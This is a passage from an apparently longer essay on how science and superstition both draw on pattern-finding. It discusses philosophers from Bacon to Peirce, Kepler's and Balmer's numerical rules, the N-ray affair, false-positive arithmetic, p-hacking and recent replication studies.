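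Creative achievement in the sciences seems to depend on intellect, the other half of the trait. In *Openness to Experience and Intellect Differentially Predict Creative Achievement*, Kaufman, Quilty and colleagues (2016) combined four samples totaling about 1,000 people. Intellect predicted achievement in the sciences, perhaps partly because it goes with general mental ability. Openness in the narrow sense, the personality trait most closely linked to false alarms, predicted achievement in the arts but not in the sciences. This makes sense, since a meaningless resemblance can be useful in a poem but is rarely useful in chemistry. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies measured false alarms and scientific achievement in the same people.

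Creative people also seem to see somewhat different things in noise than believers do. In *Creative, yet not unique?*, Rominger, Papousek and colleagues recorded the meanings people found in random arrangements. People who described themselves as having many creative ideas found more meanings than others, and so did believers in the paranormal. But the creative people's extra meanings were ones that other participants had also found. Only the believers also found more meanings that nobody else saw. People can more easily learn which of their discoveries are real when others can see them too, though none are real in random arrangements.

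In all three studies in *Experiencing more meaningful coincidences is associated with more real-life creativity?* (Rominger, Fink and Perchtold-Stefan, 2024), people who experienced more meaningful coincidences in everyday life also did more creative things and had more creative achievements. They were not consistently more open or higher in creative potential, so it is doubtful that seeing coincidences makes people better at having ideas. People who write, make music and work on projects may simply encounter more events that could coincide. The number of coincidences a person noticed also changed from day to day, along with both good and bad moods, which suggests that it depends on circumstances as well as character. In a preregistered study, however, moods explained little of the link between coincidences and creative activity.

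## Do scientific ideas begin as the same kind of guess?

If the filter claim is right, a scientist's first ideas are much like anyone else's, and only testing sets them apart. There are few experiments on where scientists get their ideas, but philosophers have argued about it since the seventeenth century.

Francis Bacon thought that scientists and superstitious people both tend to assume more order in the world than there is. *The New Organon* (1620) gives examples from the science of his time. Astronomers believed that the heavenly bodies moved in perfect circles. Philosophers had added fire to earth, water and air to make a set of four elements, and claimed that these differed in density by a factor of ten.

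Bacon also tells of a man in a temple who saw pictures of people who had made vows to the gods and then survived a shipwreck. When asked whether he now admitted the gods' power, the man asked where the pictures were of those who had made vows and drowned. Bacon thought that all superstition relies on overlooking such cases, and that scientists make the same mistake in subtler ways once they like a theory.

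But Bacon only partly supports the filter claim, because he wanted to change how people find ideas as well as how they test them. He thought that errors in the mind's first steps could not be corrected later. He wanted investigators to work slowly from particular observations to more general statements, instead of leaping to a grand theory and then defending it.

### Habit

David Hume asked why we expect a flame to be hot. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, part of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argued that this expectation doesn't come from reasoning. We can learn as much by reasoning about one circle as about all of them, but nobody who had seen only one body move when struck by another could infer that every body would do so. The thousandth collision is no different from the first, so the change must be in the observer, who has formed a habit. Hume called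 this habit "custom" and thought that all inferences from experience depend on it.

Hume also thought that one idea leads to another through resemblance, closeness in space or time, and cause and effect. The first two are nearly the same as the principles of similarity and contact that Frazer later used to explain magic. Hume used his principles to explain why superstitious people like the relics of saints. Something a saint once owned makes the thought of the saint more vivid, as a portrait does with an absent friend. He added that a portrait has this effect only on someone who already believes that the friend exists. A relic can therefore strengthen a belief but not create it.

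If physics and superstition both rest on habit, it isn't obvious why anyone should prefer physics. Peter Millican, in his *Introduction* (2007) to the *Enquiry*, reads Hume as defending disciplined science and condemning superstition, even though Hume gave human reason a humble basis. Hume's answer in the *Enquiry* is that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence. A habit based on a thousand cases without an exception deserves more trust than one based on a few striking cases.

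### Which comes first, the pattern or the repetition?

Karl Popper accepted Hume's view that no number of observations can prove a general law, but rejected his claim that expectations come from repetition. In *Science* (1957), he described puppies that sniffed once at a lit cigarette, ran away and refused to come back. Days later they bounded off, sneezing, at the mere sight of a cigarette or a roll of white paper. Hume knew that one striking experience can create an expectation, and explained this by a general habit that people have built up from many earlier repetitions. Popper thought the puppies had not lived long enough to form such a habit.

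Popper's main argument is logical. No two events are exactly alike. A roll of paper differs from a lit cigarette in most respects, including smell, and it repeats an animal's experience of the cigarette only if the animal groups the two together, for example by shape and colour. The animal must therefore have some way of grouping things before it can experience a repetition. If it had learned this from earlier repetitions, it would have needed a way of grouping those too, and so on without end. Popper concluded that animals and people are born with expectations, including the expectation that they will find regularities. He made the same point to physics students in Vienna by telling them to take a pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed, which led them to ask what he wanted them to observe.

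Popper therefore reversed Hume's order. He argued that people guess at regularities first, rather than learning them from repetition, and discard the guesses later if observations show that they are wrong.

A 1966 experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling supports the idea of inborn expectations. Rats drank flavoured water while each lick set off a light and a click. Rats that then became ill later avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while rats that got an electric shock avoided the light and noise but not the flavour. The rats were already inclined to link sickness to food before the experiment gave them any evidence. A similar inclination probably led the diner to blame the mussels rather than the restaurant's wallpaper.

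Popper went too far, though, when he called induction (inference from many observations) a myth. His argument shows that a learner must start with some standard of similarity. Given such a standard, repetition can produce expectations, as Hume said. Popper accepted that a machine could learn laws from repeated sequences of coloured counters if its makers had decided what counted as similar. Animals could have acquired such a standard through evolution.

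### Myths as raw material

If people are born expecting regularities, they will look for them even where there are none, and hold on to those expectations too long. Popper called this dogmatic thinking. In 1919 he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who traced most behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and said that his "thousandfold experience" made him sure. Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience.

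Popper thought some dogmatism was necessary, because a person who drops an idea at the first setback may never find out that it was nearly right. He also thought people need ideas before they can criticize them. He concluded that science must begin with myths, and that the Greeks added the custom of passing on a theory together with an invitation to improve it. In his view, Einstein learned by trial and error, as an amoeba does, but he also deliberately looked for his errors.

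One of his examples is the theory that the moon causes the tides, which grew out of the astrological belief that heavenly bodies influence events on earth. According to Popper, Galileo wrongly rejected the theory because of this origin, and Newton was reluctant to accept it.

Popper held all three versions of the thesis that science and superstition share a source. He thought that the same process of guessing produces both myths and scientific theories, and that criticism separates them. He also described a "need" to find regularities, and took children's pleasure in finding them as evidence of it. But that pleasure doesn't show that people with a greater need for regularities make better scientists.

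### A talent for guessing

Popper attributed the success of science partly to luck and ingenuity. The American philosopher Charles Peirce, who died in 1914, thought that luck couldn't be enough. He called the step from a surprising fact to a possible explanation "abduction". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, he held that if someone observes a surprising fact, and that fact would not be surprising if a certain hypothesis were true, then there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true.

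Termites would make a granary's collapse unsurprising, for example, but so would a witch who could bring down granaries, so both explanations fit the scheme. This supports the shared-capacity claim. It would not have troubled Peirce, who thought scientists should go on to work out the consequences of a hypothesis and test them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a more damaging objection in 1958, which was that the hypothesis already appears in the second premise, so someone must have thought of it before the reasoning starts. The scheme can at most give a reason to take an idea seriously, and doesn't explain where the idea came from.

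Peirce himself attributed scientists' guesses to instinct. He pointed out that a scientist who gets a surprising result doesn't consider the positions of the planets, or what the dowager empress was doing five hours earlier. If scientists had to try such hypotheses at random, they would never have made any progress. Paavola (2005), in *Peircean abduction*, quotes his estimate that human insight is wrong more often than right, but not "overwhelmingly" so.

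Strict tests are of little use to a researcher who never thinks of a correct hypothesis. Suppose she has time to test 20 hypotheses. If each has a 10% chance of being right, she has about an 88% chance of testing at least one that is. If each has a one in 1,000 chance, her chance falls to about 2%, even if her tests are just as strict.

Peirce compared this instinct to that of a newly hatched chick, which does not go through every possible theory before it thinks of picking something up and eating it. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he wrote that humans, too, have certain natural beliefs that are true, some about forces and others about minds. He had rejected this kind of argument in 1883, objecting that if the mind had a special talent for true theories, a good guess would be probable because of that hidden fact about the mind, and the form of reasoning would contribute nothing. Paavola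 suggests treating the inference and the instinct as separate.

Peirce also told a story to show the instinct at work. Someone stole his watch and overcoat on a boat, so he had the waiters line up and chatted with each of them. He found no clue, but he told himself that he must name the thief anyway, and by the time he had turned round he was certain which waiter it was. He was right. Peirce thought he had noticed something without being aware of it, which is possible, but his evidence has the same flaw as the pictures in Bacon's temple, because people who guess wrong are less likely to write about it.

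Scientists' good guesses may come more from learning than from instinct. *Charles S. Peirce and the Light of Nature* notes that Peirce took the idea of a natural light from Galileo, and describes it as a tendency of experienced, informed scientists to guess right. Well-educated people took the influence of the planets seriously for centuries, and a modern chemist ignores it because earlier generations found that the planets made no difference. Peirce's argument is therefore strong evidence that scientists guess better than chance, which counts against the filter claim, but weak evidence that this ability is innate.

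### Finding an idea and justifying it

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named a distinction that others had long relied on. The context of discovery covers how someone came to think of an idea, and the context of justification covers the reasons for accepting it. The standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said in 1890 that the ring structure of benzene had come to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The evidence for the ring comes from chemistry, not the daydream. For example, replacing any one of benzene's six hydrogen atoms with a chlorine atom always gives the same compound, as expected if all six had equivalent places in a ring.

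Popper sharply separated coming up with a theory from testing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports that he thought logic enters only at the testing stage, and that he quoted Einstein's remark that no logical path leads to the most general laws of science. The filter claim, that science and superstition differ only in how ideas are tested, needs some such distinction.

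Norwood Russell Hanson objected in 1958 that scientists can have good reasons for proposing a hypothesis before they have good reasons for accepting it. For example, it may resemble one that has worked elsewhere. Frankfurt read abduction as a reason for taking an idea seriously, which also falls between the two contexts.

A further objection is that how someone found an idea can affect how strongly the facts support it. A formula that fits five numbers is impressive if it was the first one its author tried, but much less so if he tried a thousand. In astronomy and physics, people have found several formulas and models by looking for neat patterns in a few numbers, and some of these turned out to be true.

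### Kepler's harmonies

In 1595 Johannes Kepler was a 23-year-old mathematics teacher in Graz who also made astrological forecasts. He wanted to know why there were six planets, the number then known, and why they were spaced as they were. He found an answer in geometry. There are only five regular solids, shapes such as the cube whose faces are all identical, and six planets have five gaps between them. Kepler imagined each planet moving within a spherical shell, with one of the solids fitted between each shell and the next.

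Each solid then fixes the size of one gap. The ratio in the table is the inner planet's greatest distance from the sun divided by the outer planet's smallest distance:

| Gap | Solid | Ratio the solid requires | Modern value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saturn and Jupiter | Cube | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Jupiter and Mars | Tetrahedron | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Mars and Earth | Dodecahedron | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Earth and Venus | Icosahedron | 0.79 | 0.74 |
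| Venus and Mercury | Octahedron | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The fit is surprisingly good, but Kepler could put the five solids in any order. The cube and the octahedron require the same ratio, as do the dodecahedron and the icosahedron, so the possible orders gave him 30 different sets of ratios to choose from. The scheme is false. The planets have no shells, and since William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, there have been too many known planets for five solids.

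Kepler later worked with the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, which were usually accurate to about two arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree. He spent years trying to fit a circular orbit to Mars. One version gave the planet's direction correctly but its distances from the sun incorrectly. When he corrected the distances, the directions were wrong by up to eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Kepler remarked that Ptolemy could have ignored such an error because ancient observations were no more accurate than that, but that he could not because he had Tycho's. He gave up the circular orbit and in 1609 published the correct one, an ellipse.

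Kepler kept looking for harmony. In *The Harmony of the World* (1619) he worked out which musical intervals matched the planets' fastest and slowest speeds. The same book contains his third law, which says that the square of the time a planet takes to go round the sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from it. Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the sun as the earth is, and takes 11.86 years to go round. The cube of 5.20 is 140.6, and the square of 11.86 is 140.7. He wrote that the idea came to him in March 1618, that he rejected it because of an arithmetic mistake, and that when he returned to it in May the agreement was so good that he thought he was dreaming.

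Kepler's third law also holds for the moons of Jupiter, and in 1687 Newton showed that it follows from gravity. The musical intervals Kepler found in the planets' motions led to nothing. He reached both through the same search, which is good evidence that science and superstition draw on the same capacity for finding patterns.

Kepler's case complicates the view that scientists test their own ideas more strictly than other people do. He dropped a circular orbit because of an error of eight arcminutes, but he kept the solids for the rest of his life, though the distances they predicted were wrong by up to about an eighth. In 1619 he explained the misfit by saying that God had adjusted the distances to produce the musical harmonies. Other astronomers later discarded the solids.

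### A rule that worked until it didn't

In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Titius described a simple rule for the planets' distances from the sun, which Johann Bode made famous a few years later. Start with 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, doubling each time after the 3. Add 4 to each number and divide by 10. The result is the distance in units of the earth's distance:

| Planet | Rule | Actual distance |
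| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| (Ceres) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| (Uranus) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| (Neptune) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Nobody knew of the bodies in brackets when Titius wrote. Uranus fitted the pattern well when it was discovered, and astronomers became so confident that some organised a search for the missing planet at 2.8. Giuseppe Piazzi, who was compiling a star catalogue, found Ceres at almost exactly that distance on the first day of 1801. Ceres turned out to be only the largest of many asteroids.

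In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to work out the position of an unknown planet. Both began by assuming a distance close to the one given by the Titius-Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the sun. Johann Galle found Neptune in 1846, within a degree of the place Le Verrier had predicted, but it was much nearer to the sun than the rule allowed.

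The rule had passed two tests that its creators couldn't have rigged, and it was still wrong. Its fit with the planets may not have been pure coincidence, though. In 1998 Wayne Hayes and Scott Tremaine generated random planetary systems on a computer and kept those whose planets were far enough apart to be stable. These generally fitted a rule of this kind about as well as the real solar system does. So the planets' distances do have a rough pattern, but almost any stable system would show one like it.

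### Balmer's four lines

Hydrogen gives off light of only certain colours, which appear as separate lines when a prism spreads the light out. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a 60-year-old mathematics teacher at a girls' school in Basel, looked for a formula that would give the wavelengths of the four visible lines. He was not a physicist, and his earlier publications included a reconstruction of the temple in the prophet Ezekiel's vision. He noticed that the wavelengths were all simple fractions of one number, about 364.56 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The fractions were 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. They don't look like a series until 4/3 is written as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32. Then the top numbers are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each bottom number is 4 less than the top one:

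wavelength = 364.56 × m² / (m² − 4)

| m | Formula (nanometres) | Measured by Ångström |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 656.21 | 656.21 |
| 4 | 486.08 | 486.07 |
| 5 | 434.00 | 434.01 |
| 6 | 410.13 | 410.12 |

A colleague then told Balmer that astronomers had found more hydrogen lines in the light of white stars, and the formula fitted those closely too. Balmer suggested that replacing the 4 with another square number might give further series of lines, which physicists later found.

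Balmer couldn't say why the formula worked, and nobody else could until 1913, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies. Rearranging Balmer's formula shows the connection:

1 / wavelength = (4 / 364.56) × (1/2² − 1/m²)

According to Bohr, the electron's energy in orbit number m is proportional to −1/m², and the atom gives off light when the electron drops from a higher orbit to a lower one. Each term in the brackets corresponds to one of the two orbits. Bohr could calculate the constant in front of the brackets from the electron's mass, its charge and another known constant, and his result was about as accurate as the measurements he used.

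When Titius and Balmer published, each had a neat rule that fitted a few numbers, but no explanation for it. An expert could still have seen that Balmer's rule had stronger evidence. Titius chose three numbers (4, 3 and the doubling), left a gap where there was no planet and made an exception for Mercury, and matched six distances to within about 5%. Balmer chose one constant and a simple pattern of whole numbers, and matched four wavelengths to within one part in 40,000. With so little freedom to adjust the formula, he was very unlikely to have got such a close match by luck. The numbers that suggested the idea were therefore also evidence for it, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp distinction between discovery and justification.

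### Are scientists big children?

Alison Gopnik, who proposed the theory drive, thinks that children and scientists form theories in the same way. In *The Scientist as Child* (1996), she reversed the usual comparison and wrote that "scientists are big children". Part of her argument is that humans have done organised science for only about 500 years, too short a time to have evolved abilities for it. Scientists must therefore be using abilities that evolved for something else, which Gopnik suggests was the enormous amount of learning that children have to do.

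Unlike babies, scientists reflect on their theories, publish them, work in institutions and divide up the labour. Gopnik replies that reflection can't be essential to science, because scientists are often unaware of how they came to accept a theory. She argues that scientists divide up the labour because their evidence is harder to get. A child can learn how objects fit inside each other with some mixing bowls, but a physicist looking for the Higgs boson needs funding from Congress. She compares science to rose breeding, which depends on fashion and commerce but works through the same process of inheritance as in the wild.

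She also thinks that children and scientists respond to awkward evidence in similar ways. They ignore it at first, then patch the theory with extra assumptions, and abandon the theory only when they have an alternative. Kepler's musical adjustments to his solids are an example of this patching. In an experiment that Gopnik published with Janet Astington in 1988, children saw a sweet box and then found that it contained pencils. When asked what they had thought was in the box before it was opened, many three-year-olds answered "pencils". They hadn't yet grasped that people can believe something false, and their own mistake didn't teach them this.

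The strongest part of Gopnik's case is that children all over the world reach much the same understanding of objects and minds at about the same age, as if they were following the evidence. But children, unlike scientists, have adults around them who already know the answers and want to pass them on. If those adults believe in witches, the children usually come to believe in them too. In the 1980s, the psychologist Deanna Kuhn and her colleagues found another difference. When they asked children what a set of results showed about whether certain foods caused colds, many instead explained why their own theory made sense. Scientists have to be able to separate theory from evidence, and they generally learn to do this at school and university.

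### Is science unnatural?

The philosopher Robert McCauley reached nearly the opposite conclusion, first in a chapter of the same book where Gopnik set out her theory drive and later in *Why Religion Is Natural and Science Is Not* (2011). By "natural" he means abilities like walking or recognising faces, which nearly all children learn early, without lessons or special equipment. He thinks religion relies on such abilities, including noticing agents and working out what they want, which would explain why every known society has had religion. Science depends on writing, mathematics, instruments and years of training, and has flourished in only a few times and places. Many societies have had excellent tools without science, because people can improve a boat or a bow without a theory of why it works.

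McCauley also points out that science keeps producing ideas that contradict common sense, such as a moving earth. Religious ideas contradict it much less. A ghost, for example, is a person without a body. Scholarly theology is as counterintuitive as science, and ordinary believers drift away from it. In 1996 Justin Barrett and Frank Keil found that people who said God could attend to everything at once often retold a story as though God had finished dealing with one person before turning to the next.

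A 1980 study by Michael McCloskey and his colleagues is a problem for Peirce's idea that people have good instincts about force. The researchers asked students to draw the path of a ball after it shot out of a curved tube. The ball goes in a straight line, but many students drew a path that kept curving. If natural beliefs about forces are often wrong, scientists must have got their good guesses about them from somewhere else.

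McCauley may underestimate how old some parts of science are. Louis Liebenberg, who has worked with San trackers in the Kalahari, argues that tracking involves a kind of science. When the trail disappears, trackers have to guess where the animal was going, look for signs there, and revise their guess if they find none. They train for years, but they don't need writing or a laboratory.

Gopnik and McCauley disagree less than their titles suggest, because she describes how people form and revise theories, and he describes what scientists need to do it well. Scientific ideas also differ in how much training they require. Balmer, an amateur, found his formula from four wavelengths, and many people who enjoy number puzzles could have done the same. Bohr explained the formula by combining it with other physicists' recent work on atoms and radiation. He had to know that work, but he didn't have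 to be better than other people at seeing patterns.

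## What turns a guess into reliable knowledge?

Training improves scientists' guesses, but it doesn't stop them from seeing things that aren't there. In the spring of 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. Physicists had discovered X-rays only eight years earlier, so another kind of ray seemed plausible. Blondlot detected N-rays by a slight brightening of a small electric spark and, later, of a faintly glowing screen. According to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, scientists soon published hundreds of papers on N-rays. They reported that the rays went through wood and metal but not water, that frogs and human brains gave them off, and that a brick could store them.

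Many other physicists saw nothing. Blondlot and his supporters replied that the other physicists' eyes were not sensitive enough, which was possible, since the effect was supposed to be barely visible. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood, who had also failed to see the rays, visited Blondlot's laboratory. He described the visit in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*

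Wood's hosts showed him a spark that was supposed to dim whenever he put his hand in the path of the rays. He saw no change, and they blamed his eyes. He then asked them to watch the screen and tell him when his hand was in the way. They reported changes while he held it still, and when he moved it, their reports were unrelated to the movements.

Next they showed him an aluminium prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, with bright and dark places at fixed positions. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark room, but the experimenter still found the bright places in the same positions. Wood also asked his hosts which way round he had placed the prism. They were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue, though guessing would give that result one time in eight, so this test proves little by itself. Another observer thought that holding a steel file near his eyes helped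 him see a dim clock face, but he could see it just as well when Wood swapped the file for a piece of wood.

Within months almost nobody outside Nancy believed in N-rays. Blondlot went on studying them for years.

### What each safeguard removes

False positives arise in several ways, and no single safeguard prevents them all. A randomly chosen control group guards against crediting a cause with something that would have happened anyway, such as recovery from a cold. Wood's removal of the prism was also a control, because it repeated the experiment without the supposed cause.

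Blondlot's laboratory already compared results with and without the rays, but the observers knew which was which. Even the photographs, which looked like objective evidence, had this flaw. The experimenter built up two images, one with the rays and one without, in alternating five-second exposures, shifting the plate by hand. Wood suspected that the experimenter was unconsciously exposing one image for slightly longer. The spark's brightness also varied by about a quarter from moment to moment.

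Blinding means hiding from the observer which case is which. Wood proposed using two sealed screens that looked the same, one containing wet paper, which supposedly blocked N-rays, and the other dry paper, which didn't. One person would choose a screen for each of a dozen or more photographs and record the choice, and another would expose the photographs without knowing it. If the rays did nothing and the choices were random, someone sorting twelve photographs by brightness would get them all right about once in 4,096 attempts.

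An observer who is ready to report a brightening will sometimes report one that didn't happen, which signal detection theory calls a false alarm. Blinding makes false alarms as frequent for one screen as for the other, so they cancel out in the comparison. It doesn't improve the observer's eyesight or make them less ready to report a brightening.

It is less clear how much expectations usually distort results. Robert Rosenthal's famous experiments in the 1960s suggested that experimenters tend to find what they expect. In 1968 Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver criticised research of this kind for poor methods, including searching the data for significant results. They accepted that expectations can bias an experiment, but thought this happened less often and mattered less than Rosenthal's early work implied. Dorothy Bishop notes in *The psychology of experimental psychologists* that Rosenthal's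 work is still better remembered than their criticism.

Making a prediction helps guard against explanations fitted to the result. Someone who already knows what happened can nearly always find an idea that accounts for it, as Bloomberg did with the bond prices. Someone who makes a prediction first can still be right by luck, but has fewer ways of being right.

Replication makes it less likely that a result is due to luck. If a useless treatment has a 5% chance of appearing to work in one experiment, it has a 0.25% chance of appearing to work in both of two experiments. This holds only if the errors in the two experiments are independent. Dozens of scientists reported confirming Blondlot's N-rays, which do not exist, but they used his method and shared his expectations.

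Rivals can find mistakes that a claim's supporters share, because rivals have a motive to look for them. Wood suggested that the physicists who said they could see N-rays and those who couldn't should do experiments together, as Crémieu and Pender had done the year before in a dispute about a different effect. But rivals don't catch everything. Gilovich's critics took more than thirty years to find the important mistake in his study of the hot hand, though they had every reason to look for one.

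### The arithmetic of screening

Even careful testing lets some false ideas through, and how much this matters depends on how many of the ideas were true to begin with. The medical researcher Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out the relationship. Let R be the number of true hypotheses in a field divided by the number of false ones. The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and the error rate is its chance of "detecting" one that isn't. By convention, researchers usually aim for an error rate of 5% and call a result that meets this standard "statistically significant". Then

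share of findings that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + error rate)

Suppose that scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With 80% power they find 80 of the true ones. With a 5% error rate they also accept 45 of the 900 false ones. They now have 125 findings, and 64% of them are right. If they analyse their data so flexibly that the error rate rises to 30%, they accept 270 false hypotheses, and only 23% of their findings are right. (Flexible analysis would also rescue about five of the true effects they had missed, which raises the figure to 24%.)

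| Testing | True hypotheses in 1,000 | True findings | False findings | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% power, 5% error rate | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 80% power, 30% error rate | 100 | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| 20% power, 5% error rate | 100 | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| 80% power, 5% error rate | 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 80% power, 5% error rate | 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |

The first row and the last two rows use the same test. Its findings are mostly right when half of the hypotheses are true, and mostly wrong when only one in 100 is. This is a problem for the filter claim if it means that testing alone explains why science is reliable. Peirce was right that scientists also need good guesses.

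Replication helps a great deal. If other scientists repeat all 125 findings in the first row with the same power and error rate, 64 of the true ones will pass and only about two of the false ones, so 97% of the survivors are right. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) made this point in reply to Ioannidis, in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. However, 16 true findings fail. And if the original studies and the replications are both flexible enough to have a 30% error rate, 81 false findings pass alongside the 64 true ones.

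Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 genetic variants, of which perhaps ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. A study with 60% power should find six of them, along with about 5,000 that have nothing to do with the disease. Early research on genes and disease was indeed unreliable. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of 166 reported links that researchers had studied at least three times, of which only six replicated consistently. Geneticists now demand much stronger evidence before they accept a link, and their results replicate far more often.

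The arithmetic doesn't prove the claim in Ioannidis's title, because in most fields nobody knows how many hypotheses are true. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false findings are more common than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular. They objected that Ioannidis's model made it impossible for any study to provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that they had misrepresented him, and that in his examples the chance that a finding was true ranged from 0.1% to 85%, depending on the kind of research.

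### How to make people younger

Ordinary researchers can reach an error rate of 30% without cheating or noticing. The psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how in *False-Positive Psychology* by setting out to prove something impossible. In their study, 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, the researchers found that those who heard the Beatles were, according to their birth dates, nearly a year and a half younger than the others (20.1 against 21.5), a statistically significant difference.

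The students and the statistics were real. But the researchers had not reported that they had played a third song to other students, asked many other questions, and checked the results after every ten or so students. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was no bigger than chance would often produce.

Simmons and colleagues then simulated 15,000 experiments in which nothing was going on and counted how often a researcher could report a significant result:

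| What the researcher decides after seeing the data | False positives |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten more people to each group | 7.7% |
| Whether to allow for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to leave out one of three groups | 12.6% |
| All of these except leaving out a group | 30.9% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

Each of these choices is easy to defend. In one survey, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to stop collecting data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that they and their colleagues had known such practices were wrong, but had thought them about as serious as jaywalking. The simulations persuaded the three researchers that the practices were more like robbing a bank.

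### One test is enough

A researcher can have this problem after running only one test. *The garden of forking paths* (2013), by the statistician Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, gives an imaginary example. A researcher thinks that Democrats will do better on a maths problem about health care, and Republicans on one about the military. If she finds this pattern only among men, she can say that men are more ideological. If she finds it only among women, she can say that women are more sensitive to context. She sees one of these patterns in the data, tests it, and truthfully reports that she ran a single test. But she would have tested whichever pattern had appeared by chance. If there are five such patterns, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing, at least one will appear 23% of the time.

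Gelman and Loken's real examples include nine experiments, published by the psychologist Daryl Bem in 2011, that seemed to show that people can sense the future. In the first, 100 students guessed where a picture was about to appear on a screen. They beat chance when the picture was erotic but not otherwise. Bem insisted that he had predicted this from earlier research. Gelman and Loken didn't doubt him, but pointed out that if the students had done worse than chance with erotic pictures, he could have said that arousal interfered with their ability. According to *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology*, independent teams repeated Bem's experiments and failed to get his results.

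In *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", the psychologist Norbert Kerr named and criticised a related habit, in which researchers present an idea they got from their results as though they had thought of it beforehand. The psychologist Mark Rubin, in the post *The Costs of HARKing*, compares this to a Texan who fires at a barn and then paints targets around the bullet holes.

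Rubin nevertheless thinks HARKing does less damage than people suppose. In a longer article with the same title, Rubin (2022) imagines a researcher who gives students an apple a day, measures many things, and finds that their mood has improved. She then discovers published evidence that vitamin C improves mood and that apples contain it, and writes up the study as if she had expected the result. Rubin argues that readers can judge the reasoning about vitamin C without knowing when she thought of it, and then count the result as further evidence.

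He is right that the date of an idea doesn't change the evidence about vitamin C. But if she measured 20 unrelated things and the apples did nothing, she had a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result, and readers who hear only about mood will think the chance was 5%. The harm comes from hiding the other 19 results, and she could have hidden them even if she had held her hypothesis for years. Balmer also found his formula after seeing the numbers, but it gave him very little room to choose.

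In *A manifesto for reproducible science* (2017), Munafò, Nosek and colleagues blame errors like these partly on apophenia, together with confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits one's expectations) and hindsight bias. They warn that flexible, automated analysis makes the problem worse. When one researcher analysed a single set of brain scans in almost 7,000 ways, over 90% of the brain appeared to be active in at least one of them. They also count the ability to see unexpected patterns as a hallmark of scientific creativity, and give John Snow's work on cholera as an example. This is close to the shared-capacity claim, but they assume it without testing it.

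### Half of the findings

Researchers have to repeat a large number of published studies to find out how often this goes wrong. In 2026, researchers published results from the largest such project in the social sciences, which involved 865 people. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) describes attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in fields such as psychology, economics and education. Most of the new studies were almost certain to detect an effect as large as the original one.

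Only 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a significant result in the same direction. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation instead of 6%. Some decline was inevitable because the project repeated only positive findings, and a study that overestimates an effect by chance is more likely to report a positive finding. The replication rate ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions of success.

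In about 10% of papers, the new study found a significant effect in the opposite direction. If the original effects didn't exist, this should have happened in only about 2.5% of replications. Some effects probably differ between places or periods, and some of the replications may have been flawed.

Earlier projects had similar results. Zimmer (2026), in the New York Times, reports that a project about a decade earlier replicated 39% of 100 psychology papers, and that a project on cancer biology replicated fewer than half of the results it tested. In 2025 a large Brazilian team repeated dozens of biomedical laboratory experiments and also confirmed fewer than half.

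A replication rate of one half could mean that researchers had poor ideas or that they tested them badly. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 hypotheses are true and researchers find 80 of them. Half of their findings will be false if they also accept about 9% of the false hypotheses, which is not much worse than it should be. If 300 are true and they find 240, half of their findings will be false only if they accept about 34% of the false ones. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many of the hypotheses were true to begin with.

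### Writing the plan down first

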